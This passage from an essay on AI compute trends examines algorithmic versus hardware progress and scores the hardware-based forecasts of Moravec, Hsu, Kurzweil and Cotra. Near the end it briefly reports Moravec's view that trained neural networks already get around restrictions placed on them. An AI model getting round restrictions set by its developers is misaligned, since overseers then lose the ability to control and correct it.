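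The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between network size and data cuts it by 3.7, and everything else cuts it by 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all these improvements together cut it by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32 that Gundlach and colleagues credit to a decade of Moore's law. If they are right, the compute needed has fallen much more slowly for small groups than for large companies.

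This extrapolation is the weak point because, as Epoch AI notes, the LSTMs were trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) for a larger total gain of 22,000-fold. That paper allowed for improvements of this kind and concluded that they were negligible, but it relied on published models that differ in many ways at once, which could easily hide a change in slope. Gundlach and colleagues controlled for those differences, but only in very small networks.

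*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales. It considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, inventing the transformer in 2005 would have made little difference until someone could afford to train a large one.

Better data may explain much of the progress that people credit to algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Changing both reduced it about 15-fold, much less than the product of the two factors. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that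 new recipes are useful mainly because they keep large runs from failing. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues more broadly that most algorithmic progress comes from data, but reports signs that new network designs and training methods have begun to contribute more.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separate the effects of money and methods across 809 language models. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to the compute their developers used, which grew about 5,000-fold between late 2022 and early 2025. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score on a broad test fell 50-fold over a similar period. So in language models, record results have come mostly from spending more, though better methods have let others match them for less money.

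People who repeat a result may also depend directly on a model that someone else paid to train. In distillation, a small network learns from the outputs of a large one, so the large one must be trained first. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from BERT and kept 97% of its capability with 3% of the compute.

### New programs on old machines

Running modern programs on old computers is another way to test whether a change could have come earlier. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, with programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. They gave each program 15 minutes per problem on 200 problems, on a real PC from 1999 and on a computer from 2019.

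| Best result among three programs | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

New hardware alone solved 20 more problems and new programs alone solved 33 more, but the two together solved 122 more. So there was a hardware overhang by the standards of 1999, though the new programs helped much more on a new machine. The researchers also chose problems that suited the comparison, leaving out many recent ones that were too large for the old computer.

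A similar experiment in chess used Stockfish 8, which predates the program's neural network. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that it could have matched world champion Garry Kasparov on a 1994 desktop PC, three years before Deep Blue beat him with 480 special-purpose chips. The experimenter limited how many positions the program could examine instead of running it on an old PC. He calculated from old benchmarks that Kasparov's level needed 68 MIPS, when a fast 486 processor reached 70. *Measuring hardware overhang* also includes a comment in which he admits giving the program a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on such a machine.

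*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reverses the test by giving an old engine more computing power. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Processors at a similar price became only about eight times as fast over those years, so buying new hardware would not have closed the gap. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the result may differ for slower play.

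The logic programs and Stockfish 8 are hand-built, so these experiments also show that hand-built programs improve during the time it takes for hardware to become cheap enough for learned ones. In the 1994 experiment, Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as the hand-built program to reach the same high level on a 1990s processor.

The best-known rerun of a learned method is Karpathy's 2022 rebuild of a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten postcode digits. The network had fewer than 10,000 parameters and learned from 7,291 images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on the CPU in Karpathy's laptop. The original data had apparently been lost, so Karpathy used shrunken images from a later collection instead.

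| Version | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
| --- | --- |
| Original network, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| With modern training methods | 32 |
| Copy with about seven times the data | 54 |
| With both | 24 |

The modern methods included a different way to measure error, dropout, ReLUs and training on slightly shifted copies of the images. With them, training would have taken about four times as long, or 12 days on the old workstation. LeCun's group could therefore have cut errors by 60% on the computer it already had, if it had known these methods.

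But Karpathy knew which ideas had survived three decades of research, and he could test each one in a few minutes and check the score on the test digits. If finding the right combination had taken 100 attempts in 1989, at three to 12 days each, one tiny network would have needed between 10 months and more than three years of computing. Some of his modern ideas, such as a small transformer, did not help at this size, and LeCun's group could not have known that they would matter later.

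The same applies to Stockfish. Its developers ran their test games on modern computers, so a 486 could have run the finished program decades before anyone could have produced it that way. These experiments show how long the hardware for a known solution had been available, but not how soon anyone could have found that solution.

### The price of finding out

If a team needs n training runs as large as the final one, its project costs n times as much as the final run alone, and the waiting-time formula adds log₂(n) price halvings to the wait. Krizhevsky's year was long enough for 66 such runs. A group that rented its hardware and needed all 66 would have had to wait about six halvings after it could afford the final run, or about 15 years if prices halve every 2.46 years.

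Researchers usually save money by testing ideas on small networks first, but this fails when the benefit appears only at large scale. In 2020 an influential study by Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger networks and relatively little on more data. This advice was wrong, partly because the study used small networks. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested and diverge only at larger ones. They add that an idea could even make small networks worse and large ones better, in which case a laboratory with a small budget would reject it.

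The available hardware also affects which ideas people can test. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can win because it suits existing computers and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. The method for training many-layered networks and the convolutional design had both existed since the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled long streams of matrix multiplications badly. Software was also a problem, because the languages that AI students had to learn, LISP and Prolog, were built for logic. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likewise attributes slow adoption to a lack of tools, and notes that AlexNet took months of work in 2012 but can now be written in a dozen lines of code.

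Money could have bought better hardware for neural networks earlier, but at a high price. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million. If 100 laboratories had each bought two chips with a $50 million design, the design cost would have been $250,000 per chip, compared with $50 per chip if a million video-game players had each bought one. Several projects in the 1980s and 1990s built parallel machines, but without a consumer market they did not last. Hooker counts the Ring Array Processor among machines designed for logic programming, but the Berkeley group used it to train neural networks for speech.

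If Hooker is right, the price of an operation only partly measures how affordable a method is, because the same operation can be useful to one method and nearly useless to another. Her argument also weakens the case for the timing claim. If methods win because they suit cheap hardware, we never see the methods that would have won on different machines. Hooker admits that this is hard to test, since nobody can repeat the past with other chips. She gives the recent example of capsule networks, an alternative design for vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

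However, researchers have some control over how well hardware suits their algorithms. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges them to write algorithms for hardware that is not yet common, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. Google designed its TPUs to suit neural networks, while Nasu designed a shogi network to suit ordinary processors.

### What a small group can buy now

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million in rented chips, assuming an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.35 an hour, the contract price in March 2026. This estimate excludes salaries, data and earlier experiments. A group with $10,000 can afford about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1/16,000 as much.

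The table shows how long small budgets would take to match that run's result if the price of computing halves every 1.7 years. The other rates are the low end, middle and high end of Epoch AI's range for software improvement.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait with $10,000 | Wait with $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 years | 18 years |
| 2-fold | 9 years | 7 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 years | 2.7 years |
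| 50-fold | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |

The upper rows may be more realistic for small groups if algorithms help mainly at large scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may also keep their best methods and data secret, but argues that developers with small budgets would still catch up in the long run if some progress is shared. Mertens and colleagues found that between early 2023 and late 2024, methods available across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold. Individual companies had further advantages, and some got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did.

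The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A fixed budget buys only about 1.5 times as much compute each year, so the group with $10,000 falls further behind by a factor of more than three annually. Patel and Han's largest experiments used a ten-millionth of the compute in a frontier run, so independent researchers can hardly check which improvements matter at frontier scale.

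Only a few companies can now afford to set a new record in general-purpose language models. In other fields, a small group may still be able to afford the computation it needs. Reaching the low score that Mertens and colleagues tracked took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in January 2023, which would cost $200,000 at the rental price above. Later it took only 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or $4,000. Today $10,000 buys 13,000 times as much computation as AlexNet's final run used, which is plenty for a field where the data exist and the winning network turns out to be small.

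## How accurate were Moravec's forecasts?

Moravec predicted when cheap computers would match the power of the human brain, and when robots would use them, decades before anyone could check the dates. He also stated a compute requirement, a price trend and a budget in advance, which a test of the forecasting claim requires. He set the compute requirement at the power of a whole brain because he expected machines to match people at everything, not just one task.

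### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. In his 1998 paper, Moravec treated each one as reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the picture, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

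10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by that and got 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

The multiplication by 100,000 is much less certain than the figure for the retina, because it assumes that the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. Moravec could have scaled by the number of neurons instead. He put that at 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, a ratio of only 1,000, which gives 1 million MIPS. This estimate is lower by a factor of 100, so the computing would become affordable ten years earlier if prices halve every 18 months.

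The estimate also depends on efficient software. It allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He expected programs to imitate the combined behaviour of about a thousand neurons at a time instead. A program that did 1,000 operations a second at each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) would need a thousand times as much computing power as he allowed.

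Moravec checked his figure against Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue was therefore worth

200 × 10⁶ × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second,

or about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported his estimate.

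This is weak support, because he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, Kasparov's efficiency would have been 1/300, which sounds about as plausible. The result also depends on how good chess programs were in 1997. In the rerun on limited computing power, Stockfish 8 needed only about 68 MIPS to reach Kasparov's level. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov's efficiency would then be about 1 in 1.5 million.

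### The dates he gave

In his 2004 account, Moravec listed how his expectations had changed over thirty years. The table follows that list, except that the prices and dates for 1988 come from his book *Mind Children*.

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | probably still 1 trillion | a supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | late 1990s |
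| 1988 | 10 trillion | a $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | a $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | a $1,000 personal computer | before 2030 |

Moravec based his 1974 forecast on the price of transistors, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. Intel had begun to sell a whole computer on a chip, and Moravec thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could connect a million of these chips in ten years. Researchers would have used the machine to develop the programs as it grew. Nobody paid for such a project, so we can't say whether the forecast was right.

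By the end of the 1970s, Moravec had given up on an Apollo project and expected a supercomputer of the necessary power in about 20 years. That was a good forecast if he still meant a trillion operations per second. In 1998 he wrote that the most powerful supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars, could do a few trillion. But their owners needed them for physical simulations, and he saw no reason to use such an expensive machine to replace one human worker.

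The 2004 account puts the price in the 1988 forecast at $10,000 instead of $1,000, with a date of 2020 or 2030. The two versions roughly agree. In the book, the price falls ten-thousandfold between 2010 and 2030, so it halves every 18 months. At that rate, a $10,000 machine would arrive around 2025, in the middle of the range Moravec remembered.

Moravec's forecast date for a cheap machine hardly changed between 1988 and 1998, although his estimate of the computing power it would need rose tenfold. At the book's rate of price decline, the higher requirement should have delayed the date by five years. But his newer price data showed computers improving faster than he had expected, which cancelled out the delay.

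### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's 1988 forecast for a supercomputer came true about six years early and at a lower cost than he had allowed. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million, and the combined machine ran at over 10 trillion operations per second.

The best starting point for the $1,000 computer is the GTX 580, the graphics card used to train AlexNet. At its 2010 launch price, $1,000 bought a peak speed of about 3.2 trillion operations per second. The dates below for $1,000 of hardware extend that figure along the middle price trend from the AlexNet estimates, and the dates in brackets use the fastest and slowest trends. The date for a $10 million machine at the higher speed starts from the Virginia Tech price and assumes that it halves every 1.5 to 2.46 years.

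| Operations per second | Price | Moravec's date | Estimated arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 trillion | $10 million | before 2010 | 2004 |
| 10 trillion | $1,000 | by 2030 | 2015 (2013–2018) |
| 100 trillion | $10 million | none at this price | 2008–2010 |
| 100 trillion | $1,000 | before 2030 | 2023 (2018–2032) |

The 1988 forecast for a $1,000 computer was therefore about 15 years too cautious. The 1998 forecast was about seven years too cautious, but under the slowest price trend the computer would arrive after the deadline. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate" and adjusts $1,000 in 1998 for inflation to about $2,229 today. At that price, the middle estimate for 100 trillion operations moves from 2023 to 2020.

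These dates count each of a graphics card's floating-point operations as one of Moravec's instructions, which is generous to the card. An instruction might add two numbers, compare them, fetch something from memory or jump to another part of the program. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. On a graphics card, one instruction can start many such operations, but only if they are all of the same kind. No fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP per second works for every program.

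A computer is hard to rate with a single number because its speed depends on the task. Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS for general work. A graphics card that does 10 trillion operations per second is very fast for neural networks but much slower for programs with many conditional branches. The card counts as brain-scale by Moravec's 1988 figure only because neural networks consist mostly of the arithmetic it does well.

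The change from ordinary processors to graphics cards also explains why the hardware arrived so early. A trillion operations per second cost about $600,000 in the Virginia Tech machine and about $320 in a GTX 580 six years later. That is a 1,900-fold drop, compared with about 20-fold at the book's rate. Part of the drop comes from comparing the measured speed of a complete computer with the peak speed of a bare card, but much of it must come from the different kind of chip. If we start from Virginia Tech's price and halve it every 2.46 years, $1,000 would not buy 10 trillion operations per second until 2035, later than it actually did.

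Moravec's forecast for memory was much less accurate. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. That gave the brain one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio in computers, and he took the agreement as further support. AlexNet's graphics cards had about 1/500 of the memory that this ratio implies for their speed. Moravec did note that audio and video processors had much more speed per megabyte, and graphics cards are the same kind of exception. Still, $1,000 of hardware can reach his target for speed but fall far short of his target for memory.

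His figure is also for running a mind, not training one. This point comes from a list of questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro generated and Gwern published alongside his own. A computer that does 100 trillion operations per second would need over 30,000 years for the 10²⁶ operations in the largest recent training runs. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the robots' own, but even a computer that powerful would need about 32 years.

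This evidence mostly concerns h, the halving time in the waiting-time formula. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. If it bought 100 million MIPS in 2023, the price of computing halved about every 15 months, and it only had to halve every 18 months to meet Moravec's deadline of 2030. But his price forecast could be right even if a brain does a thousand times more computing than he thought. Nobody can use a fast computer to confirm his estimate of the brain until someone writes or trains a program that does what a brain does.

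### What the 1988 book claimed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, reads Moravec as predicting in *Mind Children* that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. If he is right, Moravec's most famous forecast failed badly. In February 2022, the blog Astral Codex Ten also gave 2010 as Moravec's date, according to *Hans Moravec*, an index of its archive. Gwern and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano dispute this reading.

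Moravec wrote in his book that if prices kept falling at the same rate, the computing power for "a humanlike computer" would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, and for $1,000 by 2030. This forecast covers only the hardware, not whether anyone would have written the software by then.

Other parts of the book give later dates. One heading reads "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. Some readers think this refers to intelligent machines and others only to computing power. Infobae, an Argentine news site, describes the chart behind this date as two lines that cross in 2028, one for the computing power of a person and one for that of machines. Moravec also described a robot that would work alongside people "in half a century", or around 2038. He expected it to reason far better than a person, but to see and move only about as well as one.

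Moravec was even vaguer in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, where he predicted that machines would become as complex as people "within the next century". An early reader, ^z, understood the book in much the same way. In *MindChildren*, a set of notes from about 15 years after the book's publication, ^z lists hardware and software as separate topics and says only that the raw computing power would be cheap within a few decades.

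Yudkowsky's reading makes most sense as an inference from Moravec's theory. If AI improves as fast as researchers get better hardware, a powerful enough computer in 2010 should lead to human-level AI soon afterwards. Moravec explained in 1998 that it would not, because machines with human abilities make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he thought meant about $1,000 for the "brain". Yudkowsky has suggested that Moravec may have updated his argument by then, after ten more years had made the earlier prediction look less likely.

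That is possible for the explanation, but Moravec's 1988 sentence already gave 2030 for the $1,000 computer alongside 2010 for the supercomputer. In the book, he also placed a robot with human-level sight and movement 50 years away. The text therefore supports Christiano and Gwern. If we have to give the book a date for human-level machines, 2038 fits its description of them much better than 2010.

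### The robots he expected

Moravec's forecasts about robots started well. By the end of the 1990s, research robots had computers that ran at 1,000 MIPS, the speed at which he expected robots to have a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. His essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes robots that mapped unfamiliar offices and vehicles that drove themselves across whole countries with little help. Both had seemed impossible in the 1970s and 1980s.

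His schedule for what would come next changed several times. It included universal robots, machines that can do many different jobs with different programs.

| Version | Universal robots | Human-level robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 book | no date | about 2038 |
| 1995 profile | 2010 | 2040 |
| 1998 paper | no date | by about 2048 |
| Later schedule | 2020 | 2040 |

The second row comes from *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), a profile in *Wired* magazine. The dates for 1988 and 1998 come from the phrases "in half a century" and "within another half century", so the predicted wait for human-level robots had not shortened after ten years. The later schedule delays universal robots by ten years but keeps the date for human-level robots at 2040. That leaves less time for the steps in between, which Moravec compared to the minds of lizards, mice and monkeys.

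In the later schedule, Moravec expected that by 2010 person-sized robots with the abilities of a lizard could do simple household chores. Shops sold small robot vacuum cleaners in 2010, but no person-sized robot that could clean a house. Universal robots had not arrived by 2020 either. Fortune (2026) calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream". It describes a University of New Hampshire laboratory's trial of Stretch, a wheeled robot that helps a man with dementia, for instance by leading him through exercises on its screen.

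Moravec's own vacuum cleaner is a more favourable example. He told a reporter in 2026 that his current Roborock was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026). Even by this account, robots did not do this one household chore as he had hoped until well after 2010.

Slow computers do not explain the missed dates. Moravec estimated that a robot needs 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. In 2010, the GTX 580, a $500 graphics card, did about 158 times as many operations per second. A robot has to carry and power its computer, but a card with a fraction of that speed would have been enough. Robots that handle objects still lack recorded experience to learn from. The hardware overhang for household robots has lasted at least 15 years.

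Moravec was partly right about the order in which machines would learn human skills. In 1998 he compared computers to water rising over a landscape, with arithmetic and memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Robots can now walk but are still clumsy with their hands, as he would have expected. Conversation seems to have come out of order, since language models could talk fluently about almost any subject before robots could tidy a kitchen, and without first acquiring the abilities of a lizard or a mouse.

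The forecasts for 2030 and 2040 are still open. Platt reports that Moravec expected fully conscious machines by 2030, which may never be possible to score because there is no accepted test for consciousness. The 2040 forecast is easier to check, at least in the version that Elon University quotes from the same profile, which says that by then there would be no job that people could do better than robots. Robots would have to match people at plumbing, surgery and childcare as well as office work. The 2040 date may also turn out to be too late. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects AI systems to start rapidly improving themselves in 2027.

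### Moravec's verdict in 2026

In July 2026, *New York* magazine published a profile of Moravec by Dan Kagan-Kans. According to Infobae, Kagan-Kans asked whether the 1988 prediction still held, and Moravec replied that things were roughly on track and would not take much longer. Moravec is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, and it is unclear from his answer whether he meant computing power, language models or robots.

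Moravec admitted to a large mistake about the method. Huxiu and Infobae report that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec did not take them seriously. He told Kagan-Kans that they had reminded him of a cargo cult, in which people build a control tower out of bamboo and expect aeroplanes to land. He was astonished that a program built on Hinton's "silly ideas" could suddenly pass the Turing test, in which a computer must converse well enough to seem human.

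The two accounts make Moravec's earlier view sound more opposed to learning than it was, since by 1998 he was already describing how trained programs replaced hand-made ones. He expected people to design the parts and learning to fill in the details. Neural networks left people much less to design and needed far more training compute and data than he had planned for.

The mistake also changed Moravec's view of how much control people would have. He had assumed that programmers would decide every detail of a robot's motives and write them into its modules. Because neural networks are trained rather than written, he now doubts that this kind of control will work, and he points out that networks already get around restrictions.

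Kagan-Kans also criticised the method behind the 1988 forecast. According to Infobae's summary, he argued that Moravec combined rough historical prices with a dubious estimate of the brain's computing power, then extended the result along a line that computing power did not follow smoothly. He still concluded that Moravec's emphasis on computing power was brilliant and that the prediction turned out to be accurate. Moravec told him that sometimes you just get lucky. The hardware forecast was lucky partly because of the graphics card.

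## How accurate were other forecasts based on hardware?

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for Deep Blue, made a narrower forecast than Moravec's. In 2007 he wrote that engineers could build a machine to beat the best Go players within ten years, using the kind of fast search that had beaten Kasparov at chess. A computer beat one of the best players within that time, but it relied on learned networks.

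### Hsu's Go machine

Hsu trusted search because it had improved chess programs regularly. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he explains that looking one move further ahead added 200 to 300 rating points, so faster computers made programs stronger by a fairly predictable amount. Deep Blue usually looked 12 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Hsu assumed that the best Go players calculate about as deeply as the best chess players, so he reasoned that a machine that looked 12 moves ahead in Go and judged the resulting positions properly should beat them.

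Go offers at least 200 moves per turn on average, compared with about 38 in chess, but a program can skip many of them. With alpha-beta pruning, it stops analysing a move once another is certain to be better, which cuts the effective number of choices to about its square root. With null-move pruning, it imagines giving up a turn, and if a shallow search still shows a good position, it looks no further. Hsu expected the two together to cut the number to its fourth root. Deep Blue had used only the first, so the effective number of choices per move would be

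⁴√200 ≈ 3.8 in Go, against √38 ≈ 6.2 in Deep Blue's chess.

By this estimate, a computer as fast as Deep Blue could already look 12 moves ahead in Go. Judging the final positions was harder. To tell whether a group of stones will survive, a program may have to search between 1,000 and a million positions, and a game can have more than ten groups that affect one another. Hsu hoped that a program could store the result for one part of the board and reuse it until something there changed. Judging a position would then take at most about a million steps, so the machine would have to be up to a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

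He got the million from three factors of 100. A single chip made with the newest technology could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, 480 such chips would add another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law would supply the third. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, so the new machine would search

200 × 10⁶ × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁴ positions per second.

The third factor requires the price of computing to halve every 18 months. At the middle trend for graphics cards, the price halves every 2.46 years, so it would fall by a factor of only 17 in ten years. But Hsu also had a "gut feeling" that a trillion positions a second would be enough, and his first two factors already give two trillion. If his gut feeling was right, engineers could have started building the machine at once, and the ten years were mostly for writing the program. The date therefore depended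 less on hardware prices than the calculation suggests.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, a year and a half before Hsu's deadline. Google Research's *AlphaGo* recalls that other experts were more pessimistic, predicting that a win over an elite professional was at least another ten years away. But Hsu was wrong about the method. Go programmers had already turned to Monte Carlo search, and Communications of the ACM described alpha-beta search as far too slow for Go. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, also hoped for progress from randomised search.

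Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu got the date right, but even his lower estimate of the required search speed was 5,000 times Deep Blue's, so he overestimated the necessary search by a factor of millions. His calculation also did not cover the arithmetic done on each position, and AlphaGo did far more of that than Deep Blue.

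### Kurzweil's chess champion and $6,000 brain

Chess suited this kind of forecast better because the method that succeeded was the one forecasters had expected. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and technology writer, extrapolated the rising ratings of chess programs in a 1990 book. According to a reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, he expected a computer to beat the human champion in 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997.

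Hsu's figures help explain why chess programs' ratings rose so steadily. Searching one move further ahead takes about 6.2 times as much computing and adds 200 to 300 rating points. If speed doubles every 18 months, that increase in computing (2.6 doublings) takes four years, so ratings rise by 50 to 75 points a year. In the late 1970s, a program on a supercomputer won a tournament among players rated between 1800 and 2000. At that rate, computers would reach the world champion's level of about 2900 in another 13 to 20 years, in the 1990s. Better evaluation formulas also contributed, and most programmers couldn't afford special chips like Deep Blue's. Still, chess forecasters had a measured link between computing power and results, which nobody had for intelligence in general.

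For human-level AI, Kurzweil used the brain instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection:

10¹¹ × 1,000 × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed is 200 times Moravec's, mainly because Kurzweil counted every connection between neurons and Moravec did not. Kurzweil expected a computer this fast to cost about $6,000 in today's money by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this prediction with the faster version of the iMac Pro, which cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations a second, and concludes that he was wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

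Graphics cards would have come closer to Kurzweil's forecast. At the middle price trend, $6,000 of them could do about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2019, roughly a hundredth of what he expected. They would reach his figure around 2035, or in 2026 under the fastest trend and 2055 under the slowest. Kurzweil was therefore about 16 years too early on the middle trend, while Moravec was several years too cautious. Most of the difference comes from their estimates of the brain's computing power.

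Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, ten years after he expected the hardware. If machines reach human level by then, he will have been right about the milestone even though a $6,000 computer was far slower than he thought necessary. Companies that spend billions don't have to wait for a $6,000 computer to become that fast. His hardware estimate, like Moravec's, leaves out training.

Several groups of volunteers have scored Kurzweil's other predictions. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the predictions for 2009 in the same book into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. He later did the same with 105 predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages for the 2019 predictions.

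| Year predicted | Assessors | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | a separate group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil had counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct in his own review. The volunteers' percentages are better evidence than his count, but they depend on how Armstrong divided up the text. One reader pointed out that a forecaster can derive many predictions from the single assumption that Moore's law will continue, and these will all succeed or fail together. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality, not the price of computing.

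Kurzweil predicted the method better than Moravec did. In 1999 he wrote that by 2019 most computing would go to "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms". He was right about neural networks, but genetic algorithms, which breed programs by mutation and selection, did not become as important.

### How Cotra estimated the requirement

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried in 2020 to replace the single brain estimate with a range. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then how soon someone could afford that much compute.

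For the first step she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

| Anchor | Assumption about the computing needed |
| --- | --- |
| Lifetime | as much as one brain does while a person grows up |
| Evolution | as much as all animals' nervous systems did over evolutionary history |
| Genome | enough to train a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
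| Neural network | enough to train a network that computes about as much per second as a brain |

The lifetime anchor works out to 10²³ operations, because a person of about 32 has lived for a billion seconds and Moravec estimated that the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second. By 2020, OpenAI had used about that much compute to train GPT-3, which did not transform the economy.

The neural-network anchor has three versions, which differ in how long the system must work before it can tell whether it did well. Cotra called this time the horizon. Training compute is then

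C = F × H × D,

where F is the computation per second of work, H is the horizon in seconds and D is the number of training examples. A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives her middle estimate of D as 22 trillion. With Moravec's 10¹⁴ for F, a horizon of one second gives 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while a horizon of one year gives 7 × 10³⁴. Epoch AI explains that Cotra combined all the anchors with a total weight of 90%, and kept 10% for the possibility that every one of them was far too low.

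The second step uses effective compute, which Open Philanthropy defines as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It grows each year by a factor g, the product of the growth in spending, in computing per dollar and in algorithmic efficiency. If g stays constant, the waiting-time formula becomes

T = log(K) / log(g).

Cotra's model was more complicated because its growth rates change over time. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Cotra had warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

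In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she thought that training with short horizons might be enough. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", which accounts for part of the revision.

### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong

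Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that her estimates of spending and computing per dollar were close, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data suggested that it roughly tripled each year.

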